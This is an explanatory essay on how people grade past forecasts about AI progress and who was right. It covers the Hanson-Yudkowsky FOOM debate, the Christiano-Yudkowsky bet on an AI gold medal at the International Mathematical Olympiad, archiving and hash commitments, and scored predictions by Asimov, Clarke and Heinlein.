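*Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023), one of the articles that moved, shows what graders can do with a complete record. In 2019 Open Philanthropy paid for 111 questions about AI progress on the forecasting site Metaculus. Prieto graded the 69 that had clear answers by June 2023 and linked to his spreadsheet and code. The forecasters had expected too little progress on benchmarks, which are standard tests of AI systems, and too much growth in computing power and in the number of papers. Overall, the forecasts showed no bias in either direction. A critic could have kept only the benchmark questions and reported that forecasters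 underestimate AI, or kept only the others and reported the opposite.

### Views that people voiced only in private

Views that nobody wrote down can't be found in any archive. Researchers may be more candid in private than in public, and they may later claim to have predicted something they mentioned to a few friends. The friends' memories are poor evidence, as is Minsky's later account of what he believed in 1970.

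Occasionally somebody publishes a private exchange soon after it ends. In the spring of 2011 Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell, a charity evaluator, corresponded with the investor Jaan Tallinn about MIRI's work. According to Timelines, the correspondence appeared on GiveWell's public mailing list on 18 July, less than four weeks after it ended. Records like this are much better than recollections, though people may speak more carefully when they know that others will read their words.

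### News publishers and the Internet Archive

Newspapers and magazines print many of the interviews in which researchers predict when AI will reach some milestone. Since late 2025, a growing number of these publications have stopped the Internet Archive from copying their pages. The New York Times added one of the Archive's crawlers, the programs that copy pages, to a file that lists what such programs may not read. A Times spokesperson, quoted in Techdirt's *News Publishers Are Now Blocking The Internet Archive*, said it did so because the Archive's Wayback Machine gives AI companies access to Times articles without permission.

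By spring 2026, 241 news sites in nine countries were blocking at least one of the Internet Archive's four crawlers, according to The Next Web's *News publishers are blocking the Internet Archive’s Wayback Machine*. Many belonged to USA Today Co., the largest newspaper publisher in the United States. Techdirt's *340 Local News Outlets Now Blocking The Internet Archive* (2026) reported that in May, Nieman Lab, a Harvard publication about journalism, counted more than 340 American local news outlets that limited the Archive's access. The two counts cover different groups of sites, so the difference between them doesn't measure growth. heise online's *Fighting AI training* reports that some European media also restrict the Archive.

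The Archive says in its FAQ, last updated in June 2026, that it limits bulk downloading and watches for abuse. It also quotes Andrew Deck of Nieman Lab, who found that many publishers were acting as a precaution and that none could show that an AI company had taken their articles through the Wayback Machine. That doesn't prove it never happened, since publishers may have no way of telling. Lozo (2026) points out that some of the outlets still use the Archive in their own reporting.

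Gaps have other causes besides blocking. Deck and Tameez (2025), in *The Wayback Machine’s snapshots of news homepages plummet*, found that the number of copies of 100 news homepages fell by 87 per cent between May and October 2025, after what they describe as a "breakdown" in archiving projects. Most of that fall came before the Times began blocking.

An interview in the New York Times is unlikely to vanish, because the paper keeps its own archive and libraries hold copies. Interviews in small local papers are more likely to be lost. For large publishers, the greater risk is losing the independent copies that would reveal later changes. The digital rights group EFF warns that archived pages are often the only record of articles that publishers later edited or removed, sometimes without telling readers.

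### Versions and datasets

A grader needs at least two dated copies to detect a silent edit. A tool in Internet Archive's *Wayback Machine Labs* compared 879 copies of a vaccine safety page from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and found that the page had changed three times. With so many copies, a grader can date each change closely, while two copies made ten years apart would show only that the page had changed at some point in between.

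An author can preserve an old prediction by keeping the text and marking what no longer holds. Yudkowsky published "The Plan to Singularity" on 1 January 2000 and labelled large parts of it obsolete that September, so readers can see both what he thought and when he dropped it. Wikipedia and many software sites save every version automatically, though whoever runs the site can still remove one.

Researchers can deposit large collections of forecasts with a repository that gives the data a permanent identifier. If the files move, the repository updates the address that the identifier leads to. The researcher Muehlhauser commissioned to study long-range forecasts registered his plan in advance with such a repository. He attached three spreadsheets to his report, covering the source documents, the forecasts and the evidence he used to grade the forecasts. Readers can tell from the plan that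 he later replaced one of the source documents, and they can redo any grade they doubt.

### Committing to a prediction without revealing it

Some forecasters want to be able to prove later what they predicted without revealing it now, perhaps because the forecast would give away an employer's plans. Galileo similarly sent out a scrambled sentence about Saturn in 1610 to establish that he had made a discovery. Johannes Kepler unscrambled it into a different sentence, about two moons of Mars. A good method has to hide the original text and ensure that no other text matches the published version.

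Cryptographers do this with a hash function, which turns a text of any length into a short string. SHA-256, a common one, produces 64 characters. The text "abc" always gives a string that begins ba7816bf, and changing one letter gives a very different string. Nobody has published a practical way to find two texts with the same SHA-256 string.

The forecaster proceeds as follows:

1. She writes out the forecast, m, with her name, the date, the probability and the resolution criteria.
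2. She generates a long random string, r, and puts it in front of the text.
3. She computes the hash, c = H(r ‖ m), where H is the hash function and ‖ means that one string follows the other.
4. She publishes c in a place that records the date and that she can't alter, and keeps r and m to herself.
5. When she is ready, she publishes r and m. Anyone can compute the hash again and check that it matches c.

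A match shows that she had written the forecast by the time she published c. The random string r keeps others from finding the forecast by guessing. A rival might know all of her wording except the percentage and the deadline. With 101 whole-number percentages and 50 possible years, there are only 5,050 versions, and an ordinary computer can hash them all in under a second. With r in front, the rival would have to guess r too.

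If she loses r or changes even a comma in m, she can't reproduce the hash. If the page with c disappears, she can't prove the date.

A more serious weakness is that the hash doesn't show how many other predictions she committed to. She could publish 31 hashes, one for each year from 2030 to 2060, each giving a 95 per cent chance that human-level AI will arrive in that year. If it arrives in 2041, she reveals only that year's forecast, which has an almost perfect Brier score of 0.0025. Graded on all 31, she would score about 0.87, far worse than someone who said 50 per cent every time.

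The usual defence against cherry-picking is for the forecaster to put all her predictions into one text and publish a single hash, so that she has to reveal them together. Alternatively, she can number her hashes, promise to open every one by a fixed date, and let graders count any she leaves closed as failures. Neither method stops her from publishing other hashes under false names, though a public register that checks identities would make this harder. Publishing predictions openly makes cherry-picking easier to spot, because readers can see the other predictions before the outcome is known.

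### The case against keeping everything

Even supporters of archiving accept that some things should not be kept. Built In's *A Fight Is Underway for the Internet’s Memory. Who Will Win?* mentions privacy and the cost of storage as reasons. Cost matters for an archive of more than 866 billion pages, but it matters very little for forecasts, which take up almost no space.

Privacy is a stronger objection. People on a mailing list in the 1990s were writing to a few hundred or a few thousand others, and did not expect strangers to search their messages 30 years later. Some were very young. Yudkowsky was 17 when he wrote the first version of his essay "Staring into the Singularity" in 1996, and by 2003 he had changed his mind about whether a superintelligence would necessarily follow human morality. A permanent record makes it easy to use what people wrote as teenagers against them as adults.

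Permanent records may also stop people from thinking aloud. A researcher who expects every rough guess to stay on record for decades may say only what is safe, or nothing. The record would then contain fewer bold predictions and fewer honest changes of mind, and graders would learn less from it. This effect is hard to measure because there is no record of the posts people decided not to write.

Deleting old statements doesn't make them harmless, because other people's paraphrases remain and the text that could correct them is gone. Minsky would have been better off if his rebuttal to *Life* had been easy to find. An archive that keeps dates and revisions also protects people who changed their minds, because it shows when they did so and often why.

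Another reply is that people can record the predictions they are willing to answer for and let their casual remarks be forgotten. They need to decide which remarks count as forecasts when they make them, because if they choose later, they will be tempted to pick the ones that came true.

Forecasters can also take part anonymously. Muehlhauser notes that participants in the psychologist Philip Tetlock's long study of political experts knew their answers and scores would be anonymous. Researchers could still measure how accurate the group was. But anonymity may weaken the incentive to be careful, and it prevents readers from using the record to decide whether to trust a particular forecaster.

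## Arguments on forums over who was right

People can disagree about whether a prediction came true even when its full text has been kept. The debate between Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky about how suddenly AI might overtake people fills a book of more than 700 pages, and readers still disagree about who won. Much of the arguing happens on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum. Members of the effective altruism movement try to work out how donations and careers can do the most good, and many of them worry about dangers from AI. They go back to old predictions partly to decide whose warnings to believe now.

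### Hanson and Yudkowsky on a sudden jump

Hanson and Yudkowsky debated in blog posts in late 2008 and in person in June 2011. MIRI published the texts as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), and LessWrong's guide to them has the same title.

Yudkowsky expected a "fast, local increase in capability", which he called FOOM. One AI would improve itself and become far smarter than anything else within weeks or even hours. He pictured a small team in a basement discovering a few deep insights. Hanson expected AIs, their owners and the surrounding economy to speed up together through many small improvements that spread from one project to another.

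Neither man gave a date for the main prediction. Yudkowsky summed up his view as "I don't know which decade and you don't know either". Nobody can mark the prediction wrong yet, so later readers have graded the smaller claims the two made to support their positions.

The most thorough attempt is a LessWrong post from 2023, *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, which quotes both sides with page numbers. For each claim, its author asked who would have been more surprised by the following 15 years, somebody who believed Hanson or somebody who believed Yudkowsky. These are the five claims the author found fairly easy to call:

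| Question | Yudkowsky | Hanson | Verdict in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is Cyc, a huge database of facts entered by hand, a promising route to AI? | No | Yes | Yudkowsky |
| Which will come first, AI or computer copies of human brains? | AI | Brain copies, by a small margin | Yudkowsky, slightly |
| Will AI systems easily share what they have learned? | No | Yes, as their designs converge | Hanson |
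| Will improvements in one AI project help others? | Mostly not | Yes | Hanson |
| What matters more for progress? | Better algorithms | Computing power and stored knowledge | Hanson |

The author concluded that Hanson had done a little better. But the author also noted that the third and fourth questions are nearly the same, and merging them would give each debater two wins. The author's view that computing power mattered more than Cyc seems right, but it was easier to see in 2023 than in 2008.

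The verdicts also depend on how broadly a grader reads each claim. Hanson praised Cyc because he thought an AI would need to know a lot. That general idea has held up well, since today's language models learn from vast amounts of human writing. But he also said that if knowing a lot was anywhere near as important as Cyc's creator thought, he would expect serious AI projects to import Cyc's knowledge, and they didn't. By 2011 he had partly conceded the point.

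Yudkowsky's claim about computing power also has two parts. He made a "rough estimate" that a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps even 1996, could run a mind about as smart as a person's. He also expected AI to be "mostly about algorithms rather than lots of hardware", though he couldn't rule out a large agency using huge amounts of hardware. He was wrong about how the field would advance. The computing power used to train AI systems doubled about every six months between 2012 and 2020, and the 2023 post credits it with most of the progress. Yudkowsky later put this down to the "cognitive limitations of the researchers". If he is right, a clever enough programmer could still prove the desktop estimate correct.

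Yudkowsky has claimed to be right on other grounds. In 2017 the program AlphaGo Zero learned to play Go better than any person without studying any human games. He presented this as evidence against Hanson, who had stressed the value of accumulated human knowledge. Hanson replied that it was very weak evidence, because he had always allowed that narrow tools could progress quickly without such knowledge. A grader will probably favour Yudkowsky if they look at AlphaGo Zero and Hanson if they look at language models.

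After the language model GPT-3 appeared, Yudkowsky said that Hanson had not thought something like it should exist. He recalled having argued in the debate that people can design cars although evolution gave them no "Car Design Cortex", and said that reality had gone even further in his direction than he had. The 2023 post reports a search of the book for "car", "automobile" and "cortex" that didn't find the argument. Yudkowsky may have made it elsewhere or in other words. The search did turn up his prediction that an AI able to do one difficult human job would be able to learn many others, but that prediction is about breadth, whereas he was now taking credit for predicting that a simple design would be enough.

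Other readers have judged the debate by the part they thought mattered most. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* emphasises that machine learning has advanced much faster than brain uploading, which probably makes Hanson's position less relevant than it was in 2008. Garfinkel (2022), in *On deference and Yudkowsky's AI risk estimates*, emphasised computing power and data, and thought Hanson's side fitted the past decade better. One of Garfinkel's critics replied that even Paul Christiano, a well-known AI safety researcher, thought Hanson's predictions looked particularly bad. The critic later corrected this, because Christiano thought Hanson had come out ahead on the question of sudden jumps.

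A commenter on the 2023 post suspected that its author had read Hanson's predictions in ways Hanson would not have accepted. Another reader, who reviewed the post later, wrote that if people still seriously dispute how a prediction turned out after its time has passed, "it might have been astrology the whole time". That is too harsh on the claim about Cyc, which was clear enough for Hanson to partly concede it, but it seems fair for Yudkowsky's claim that only a few insights separated AI from human level. The post's author favoured Hanson if this claim meant that progress would come from a few big ideas instead of many small ones, and Yudkowsky if it meant that the AI would have a simple design.

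### Eight per cent against sixteen

Christiano has taken over from Hanson as the best-known defender of gradual progress. In November 2021 he and Yudkowsky looked for a disagreement that would be settled soon. They found only one clear-cut example, the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest of six very hard problems for the world's best school students. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) sets out the terms.

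Paul Christiano gave an 8 per cent chance that, in any year from 2022 to 2025, an AI built before that year's International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) would be able to win gold under the time limits of the "IMO Grand Challenge", an existing competition for AI systems. He gave a 4 per cent chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem, which he defined in advance as usually number 6. Eliezer Yudkowsky had said "at least 16%". When Yudkowsky noticed that the Grand Challenge required the AI's code to be public, he restated this as more than 16 per cent for "the technical capability existing by end of 2025", and suggested testing it on old problems that the AI had not trained on.

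So the two men had forecast slightly different things, with deadlines about five months apart. There was a prediction market about the bet, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad by the end of 2025?* Christiano later said on its page that he hoped both the bet and the market would use his version, because it was much more precise.

In July 2025 an experimental OpenAI model reached gold-medal level on that year's problems. *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* (Willison, 2025) quotes Alexander Wei of OpenAI, who said the model had worked under the same rules as the students, in two sessions of four and a half hours, without tools or internet access. One commenter under Christiano's post wrote that this didn't yet meet the standards of the bet but was "pretty close to 'EY [Yudkowsky] wins'". Another thought it already satisfied Yudkowsky's wording.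 The market eventually resolved to yes, and Christiano confirmed the result.

How much should this raise anyone's opinion of Yudkowsky? The usual way to work it out is to compare the probabilities that the two forecasters gave to what happened:

new odds = old odds × (16 ÷ 8) = old odds × 2

Yudkowsky's win doubles the odds that he, rather than Christiano, has the better picture of AI. A reader who had thought the two equally likely to be right should now put 67 per cent on Yudkowsky, and one who started at 20 per cent should move to 33. It would take seven independent wins of this size in a row to go from even odds to more than 100 to 1.

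Christiano wrote in advance that an AI winning gold would earn Yudkowsky "1 bit of epistemic credit", where a bit is one doubling of the odds. If no AI won gold, Christiano would gain only about an eighth of a bit, because he had given that outcome 92 per cent and Yudkowsky had given it 84.

Doubling the weight given to the winner of a bet may be too much. Christiano first wrote that someone who gave him and Yudkowsky equal weight should give Yudkowsky twice as much if Yudkowsky won their bet. A commenter objected that neither had spent much effort on the question, and suggested a factor of about 1.05. Christiano largely agreed and moved the passage to a footnote. He explained that the bet compared a few hours of thought by each man, whereas people really wanted to know whose general view of AI was right.

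Yudkowsky had said "at least" 16 per cent, so his figure may have been higher. Christiano encouraged him to state a higher number in advance if he wanted more credit, and then treated the forecast as exactly 16. Another commenter gave 30 per cent, which would get nearly four times the weight of Christiano's 8. Traders on the prediction market gave even higher odds. One reported pushing the price down from 58 to 40 per cent soon after the market opened.

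"EY wins" therefore describes the bet correctly but can mislead readers about the forecast. Yudkowsky thought an AI gold medal unlikely, judging by the number he gave, as did the superforecasters in a 2022 tournament. His Brier score on this question is 0.71 and Christiano's is 0.85, while a forecast of 50 per cent would have scored 0.25. Christiano's forecast for the hardest problem did better, since OpenAI's model solved five of the problems but not number 6. Yudkowsky had given no figure for that problem, so the two can't be compared on it.

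The result was more informative about AI than about either forecaster. Christiano had written that a gold medal might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25 to 40 per cent, and of a very sudden takeoff from 30 to 50 per cent. Some commenters had worried that an AI could win gold by luck if that year's contest included several problems that a specialised program could solve by brute force. That would have made the medal less informative, but Wei said that OpenAI had not used a narrow method designed for the task. By then the original disagreement had become unclear, and one reader admitted to having "lost track of what the actual generating models of this disagreement were".

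### Garfinkel's review of Yudkowsky's early predictions

Ben Garfinkel published his review in June 2022, more than two months after Yudkowsky's essay suggesting that AI was almost certain to kill everyone. Garfinkel thought the essay had frightened people more because of its author than because of its arguments. He advised readers to defer to Yudkowsky no more than to any other smart person who had thought about the subject for a long time, and gave six examples of what he considered Yudkowsky's overconfidence.

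Two of the examples are predictions whose dates have passed. In 1999, aged about 20, Yudkowsky guessed that powerful nanotechnology would arrive "no later than 2010", and he thought it would probably wipe out humanity unless superintelligent AI came first. In 2001, he expected his own small team to build an AI that surpassed people between 2005 and 2020. The other examples are his position in the debate with Hanson, his confidence in his early arguments about AI risk, his use of one mathematical argument, and his failure to acknowledge the rest of the list.

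Garfinkel called the examples "cherry-picked" in a heading and said that a complete survey would look better for Yudkowsky. He gave a 50 per cent chance that he would later want to correct something.

Two of Garfinkel's examples look milder in the original wording. He left out the 2001 forecast's caveat that it was "only a guess, and heavily contingent on funding levels", and a critic restored it. The forecast still failed, because 2020 passed without such an AI, but it was more tentative than the shortened version suggests.

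Garfinkel also wrote that Yudkowsky had thought the economy could plausibly grow by 20 orders of magnitude (a factor of 10^20) in little more than a week once an AI had nanotechnology. But Hanson brought up that number. Yudkowsky replied that it "doesn't sound right", except perhaps for the very end of the process, and that reaching the critical point would take some number of years. Garfinkel put this reply in a footnote and argued that the prediction was extreme anyway. He has a point, but his main text alone makes the forecast seem more extreme than it was.

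The critic compared the nanotechnology prediction to a silly high-school essay, and pointed out that Yudkowsky tells readers on his website to treat anything he wrote in 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person. Somebody else replied that disowning an opinion doesn't remove a bad prediction from a person's record. Garfinkel thought the comparison was unfair because very few people that age decide that a new technology will probably kill everyone within about a decade and then found an organisation to prevent it. The old belief also closely resembles the one Yudkowsky holds about AI now.

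On the last example, Garfinkel had said only that he knew of no place where Yudkowsky took these mistakes into account. The critic found one in an imaginary conversation Yudkowsky had written about "a certain teenaged futurist" who made bad forecasts in 1999. In it, Yudkowsky admits the errors but objects to using them to argue that nobody else could do better. The critic conceded that the passage was obscure.

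After the discussion, Garfinkel explained that he had used the first examples that came to mind. Several years earlier, he had read old papers and mailing lists and come away thinking that each stage of Yudkowsky's career rested on some dramatic and overconfident belief. He said a second version would either defend the advice about deference properly or drop it, and might leave out the mathematical argument. He still believed the record showed a substantial bias towards dramatic predictions.

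His method can show that Yudkowsky made serious mistakes, but not how often he made them, or whether he made more than other people who wrote as much. Critics can also read what Yudkowsky thought at 20 because he put it online, while most of the people he is compared with left no similar record.

### What Open Philanthropy believed

In December 2025 Yudkowsky questioned somebody else's record, that of OpenPhil. People had often asked him in private what he thought of effective altruism, and he felt guilty about criticising its leaders where they couldn't reply. So in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (Yudkowsky, 2025), he asked readers to prove him wrong.

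He believed that Open Philanthropy and its allies in Oxford had expected human-level AI in 30 years or more, had put the risk of utter ruin at 10 per cent or less, and had based their funding on these views until ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. His main examples were a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy, with a median date about 30 years away, and a report by Joe Carlsmith that put the risk at about 5 per cent.

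The two reports are public, but much of the other evidence in the discussion was not:

| Claim | What it rested on |
|---|---|
| The two reports represented the views that decided grants | Yudkowsky's memory of what staff told him |
| Researchers in Oxford expected AI much sooner | Private charts from 2017, which one of them read out in 2025 |
| Open Philanthropy had a faster forecast before ChatGPT | A contributor's statement that a spreadsheet existed by December 2021 |
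| Advisers close to Open Philanthropy took early dates seriously in 2018 | A listener's memory of a confidential talk |
| Dario Amodei once predicted human-level AI by 2024 | A commenter's memory, with no source |

The charts are the best of this evidence. The philosopher Toby Ord had asked well-known staff at the Future of Humanity Institute to draw their forecasts without seeing each other's. Their median dates were 2024, 2032, 2034, 2034, 2034, 2035, 2054 and 2079, so the middle one was 2034, then 17 years away. These dates are good evidence against Yudkowsky's description of Oxford, though Ord's group was small and outsiders can't inspect the charts. They aren't evidence about who controlled Open Philanthropy's money.

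The charts also make it possible to check one person's memory of Ord's forecast. The philosopher William MacAskill, another Oxford effective altruist, had recalled the day before that Ord's median in 2017 was 15 years. Ord's chart showed 17. MacAskill was close and may simply have rounded the figure, but without the chart readers would have had only his recollection.

Open Philanthropy's faster forecast came out two months after ChatGPT, so a reader could suspect that its staff had waited until early dates became respectable. A contributor to the forecast replied that the basic model was in a spreadsheet by December 2021 and that the report was nearly final before ChatGPT's release. If the file still exists, its version history could confirm this. The listener at the confidential talk can't offer similar evidence. Another commenter wished that people would publish hashes of beliefs they couldn't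 reveal. Such hashes would have settled what the speakers thought in 2018.

A commenter who argued that people also make mistakes by expecting AI too soon had heard that Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, once predicted human-level AI by 2024. The commenter admitted they couldn't find a source and asked others to supply one or say if the memory was wrong. Anyone who repeats the claim without that warning will turn a rumour into a failed forecast, so it shouldn't count against Amodei unless somebody finds the original. The same comment mentioned Anthropic's official expectation of a "country of geniuses in a data center" by early 2027, which people can check.

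A researcher whose group had received money from Open Philanthropy partly agreed with Yudkowsky on the main question. The researcher thought that "~30 year median timelines" and about a 10 per cent chance of ruin were a reasonable summary of the organisation's beliefs around 2020, if it had to have a single view. But the researcher denied that Open Philanthropy had set out to promote these beliefs, and doubted that they had much effect on technical grants, because staff preferred to prepare for cases where AI came early. Another commenter had the impression that most safety funding was aimed at such cases, but didn't know how to measure it. A list of grants with the reasons written at the time would be better evidence than either impression.

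Yudkowsky also called the old forecasts bad, which is harder to establish. One commenter, titotal, pointed out that neither human-level AI nor ruin had happened yet. Another, Matthew Barnett, noted that Cotra had forecast something more demanding than human-level AI. Her forecast was for AI that could make the world economy grow about ten times faster, at 20 to 30 per cent a year. Barnett thought a date around 2050 was still reasonable for that.

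People who say that an old forecast has "held up well" or "aged badly" are often comparing it with what forecasters expect today. MacAskill said that Ord's median had held up pretty well when the predicted date was still nine years away. If expectations move back again, Ord's forecast will look worse and Cotra's better.

One commenter tried to apply the same test to Yudkowsky. In 2017 he had bet the economist Bryan Caplan at even odds that AI would kill everyone by the start of 2030, and in December 2022 he wrote that children conceived then "may have a fair chance" of living to see kindergarten. The commenter took this to mean a median of about 2028. Yudkowsky replied that he had mostly said nobody knew the date, and had called Cotra's forecast too long only because people wanted him to name a direction. Readers can still check the direction, but a forecaster who says only "sooner than that"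 is right whether the event comes one year before the forecast date or 25 years before it.

### Whether a track record should decide whom to trust

Shortly before Garfinkel's review, the forum user Jotto999 (2022) argued in *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records* that Yudkowsky had no track record. Jotto999 compares him to a financial pundit who always warns of trouble, never says when, and takes credit whenever the market falls. By the post's standard, a real record needs predictions made beforehand, clear wording, probabilities and enough cases to rule out luck. The Olympiad forecasts nearly meet the first three requirements, but they concern a single event.

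A critic complained that Jotto999 held Yudkowsky's claimed successes to this standard but welcomed Garfinkel's list of failures, which didn't meet it either. Jotto999 replied that if people suggest they have a good record of anticipating things, others may point out statements that seem wrong, even if nobody can score them. That is reasonable, as long as statements that seem right also count.

The case for using track records is strongest for readers who can't judge the arguments themselves. Garfinkel pointed out that newcomers to a subject rely on people with more expertise and need some way to choose among them. He thought that having an idea first was not enough reason to trust someone, since pioneers may be attached to the idea, or may have reached it early only because they tend to believe things before the evidence is in.

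The AI researcher Richard Ngo argued the opposite in reply. He agreed that Yudkowsky tended to be overconfident, but thought that in a new field "a mixed track record is the price of entry". Cautious people have cleaner records because they make few bold claims, so grading people by their records rewards those who say little. Ngo also thought hindsight bias made Yudkowsky look less impressive than he was, because arguments that are now familiar seem easy to invent. This may well be true, but it is hard to test because nobody knows what others would have come up with in his place.

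The two sides disagreed partly because they wanted different things from an expert. Ngo mainly wanted to know which ideas deserved attention, and for that purpose it matters little if Yudkowsky is 90 per cent sure of something when he should be only 45 per cent sure. Rohin Shah, another AI researcher, answered that people deciding how to spend money need the numbers. If AI is 99.99 per cent certain to kill everyone, preventing a deadly pandemic saves humanity's future in only one case in 10,000. At 50 per cent, it does so in one case in two, making the same work 5,000 times as valuable. Shah admitted that he had only heard second-hand that Yudkowsky gave the 99.99 per cent figure, and he became less confident of this after another person questioned it.

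Ngo's approach is harder for readers, who have to understand the arguments well enough to correct for the overconfidence. Good arguments are better evidence about whether AI is dangerous than a few selected predictions. But readers who can't follow the arguments still have to rely on someone, and a long, complete record of predictions would be a better reason than fame for choosing that person.

The journalist Dylan Matthews attended an effective altruism conference in 2015 and then wrote in Vox that speculation about AI might be drawing a valuable movement away from helping the poor. Eleven years later, in *The AI people have been right a lot*, he called it "extremely, extremely obvious" that he had been wrong. He now has much more trust in the people who were predicting very powerful AI over a decade ago.

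Some of his evidence is good, namely forecasts with dates and numbers that erred by expecting too little. He cites forecasts for 2025 that Cotra and the forecaster Peter Wildeford made at the end of 2024, which he found very accurate except for underestimating AI companies' revenues. He also cites the writer Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 projection that investment in AI infrastructure would be $520 billion in 2026. The actual figure was heading for $650 to $700 billion.

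Outcome bias is more likely to affect Matthews's judgement of the people he met in 2015. He says they made a heavy personal bet on AI, which he thought was a bad one at the time, and that it "paid off more than I could have possibly imagined". But a bet can pay off without having been wise, and their successful careers don't show how strong the arguments were in 2015. Matthews also says that this kind of speculation is still difficult, and mentions the Extropians as a group whose predictions went badly wrong.

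Matthews has a better case that he was wrong to dismiss the possibility of very rapid progress. If he had given it a 1 per cent chance and the people he disagreed with had given it 20 per cent, the outcome would favour them by 20 to 1, far more than the Olympiad result favours Yudkowsky over Christiano. But he doesn't give a probability for what he believed in 2015, so readers can't tell how large the difference was.

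He now works for Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which may also make him more sympathetic to the community. His memory of the conference may be selective too. He writes that he doesn't remember everyone he met there, but he recalls talking to Chris Olah, who later co-founded Anthropic, Amanda Askell, who shaped the personality of its model Claude, and Buck Shlegeris, who founded the AI safety group Redwood Research. Somebody who bet on AI just as confidently in 2015 but didn't succeed would have been much easier to forget.

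## Grading futurists' long records, by people and by language models

Futurists and science fiction writers have left long records of predictions, which most AI researchers have not. Some published hundreds of predictions about years that have since passed, and several people have graded these to find out how far to trust forecasts about the 2030s and 2040s. Grades for the inventor Ray Kurzweil alone range from 7 to 94 per cent correct.

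### Why old long-range forecasts teach so little

In 2019 Muehlhauser looked for studies of forecasts made at least ten years ahead, and listed seven obstacles to studying them. Vague wording, missing data and missing probabilities make a single forecast hard to grade. For example, a 1964 forecast said that a central data store with "wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. The early internet arrived on time if wide access means thousands of people, but the forecast was decades too early if it means billions.

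Even when every forecast has a clear grade, there are four more obstacles. Usually nobody recorded what a simple method, such as extending the existing trend, would have predicted, so graders can't tell whether the forecasters were skilled or the questions were easy. The forecasters often had little reason to try hard, and as far as Muehlhauser could tell, nobody connected with even the most famous exercises ever checked the results. Very few studies assigned methods to forecasters at random, so when one group did better, it is hard to say why. And forecasts about elections or fuel efficiency may be weak evidence of how well people can forecast anything else.

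Muehlhauser was disappointed with the study he had commissioned, which was meant to cover at least 400 long-range forecasts. It treated every forecast as a claim about when something would first happen. A 1975 forecast described the antennas that deep-space stations would have in 1985. The stations already had them in 1972, so the study marked the forecast wrong by 13 years. A 1978 forecast put the share of Canadian women aged 15 to 64 who would have jobs in 1990 at 55.2 per cent. The true figure was 58.5 per cent, which most people would call close, but the study marked the forecast wrong because the share had reached 55 per cent in 1985.

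Better evidence comes from Philip Tetlock's study of political experts, which people often cite for the claim that the accuracy of expert forecasts declines towards chance five years out. Muehlhauser found the decline smaller than he had assumed. The experts' probabilities missed the actual frequencies by about 15 percentage points on average for questions about the next year or two, and by about 16 for longer-range questions. On the longer-range questions, the experts were also somewhat worse at telling events that would happen from events that wouldn't. But those questions mostly looked three to five years ahead, so these figures can't show how well anyone forecasts 30 years ahead.

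The old futurists didn't name judges for their predictions, so people later graded them on their own initiative. A forecaster who can't make a distant claim precise can at least name a judge in advance. For example, a question on Metaculus asked whether certain inventors would produce "fairly convincing evidence" of a new nuclear energy source by the end of 2018. It named two people to decide, and three physicists to vote if those two disagreed. Anyone answering had to predict the judges' opinions as well as the physics, but nobody could choose a more favorable judge afterwards.

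### Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein

In *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, Karnofsky took up the economist Tyler Cowen's question of how well past thinkers predicted the future, leaving aside those who are famous for having been right. Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, had argued that AI could make this the most important century in history, and Cowen's question is a common reason for doubting such arguments.

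He chose Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein because they are known as the "Big Three" of mid-century science fiction, and are famous for their stories rather than their accuracy. One reader objected that the choice may still favor writers who predicted well, since those whose imagined futures soon looked silly may have been less likely to become classics.

The consultancy Arb Research did the grading in about eight weeks. It collected 475 files, covering roughly a third of the three men's nonfiction, and found predictions by reading and by searching for patterns in the text. It excluded fiction and predictions unrelated to technology. Scorers marked each remaining prediction right, wrong or ambiguous, and rated its difficulty from 1 to 5. Karnofsky then excluded the few predictions about events less than 30 years ahead.

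Most of the predictions had no date, so Arb generally gave them the average time horizon of the same author's dated ones. A forecast could therefore be marked wrong even though its author had set no deadline. In 1960 Clarke wrote that "the time will certainly come" when surgeons can operate on patients a world away. Arb dated this to 1997 and marked it wrong, because such operations are still rare.

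The table shows how many predictions came true, out of those that Arb marked clearly right or wrong.

| Predictions | Asimov | Clarke | Heinlein |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 23 of 52 (44%) | 129 of 277 (47%) | 19 of 60 (32%) |
| About what technology could do | 11 of 15 (73%) | 85 of 167 (51%) | 14 of 34 (41%) |
| Rated difficult (4 or 5) | 10 of 21 (48%) | 14 of 24 (58%) | 1 of 17 (6%) |
| Difficult, about technology and dated | 5 of 6 (83%) | 6 of 11 (55%) | 0 of 1 |

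Arb found another 14 of Asimov's predictions ambiguous, along with 48 of Clarke's and 7 of Heinlein's. Counting those as failures lowers the figures in the top row to 35 per cent for Asimov, 40 per cent for Clarke and 28 per cent for Heinlein.

Karnofsky thought Asimov looked quite impressive, Heinlein unserious and Clarke solid but hard to judge. In Arb's own report, *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance*, Leech (2022) concluded that the three "weren't great, but weren't terrible either". Karnofsky acknowledged that he had no benchmark for what counts as good, and published the full list so that readers could disagree. Some of the predictions counted as hits are vague. Asimov gets credit for writing in 1964 that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars, "though a manned expedition will be in the works". The first half is a good, clear forecast, but the second is hard to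 prove wrong because an expedition can be in planning for half a century.

Some of the grades depended on context. In 1949 Heinlein wrote that space travel would come "not fifty years from now, but much sooner". Arb marked this wrong, and a reader objected that Sputnik flew eight years later. The person who had collected the data replied that Heinlein meant travel for ordinary people, because the passage is about a frail aunt retiring to the Moon. The same reader also objected when Arb marked as right a prediction that a giant radar net and an electronic "brain" would control all aircraft. Arb changed that grade to ambiguous, though the reader thought the prediction was plainly wrong.

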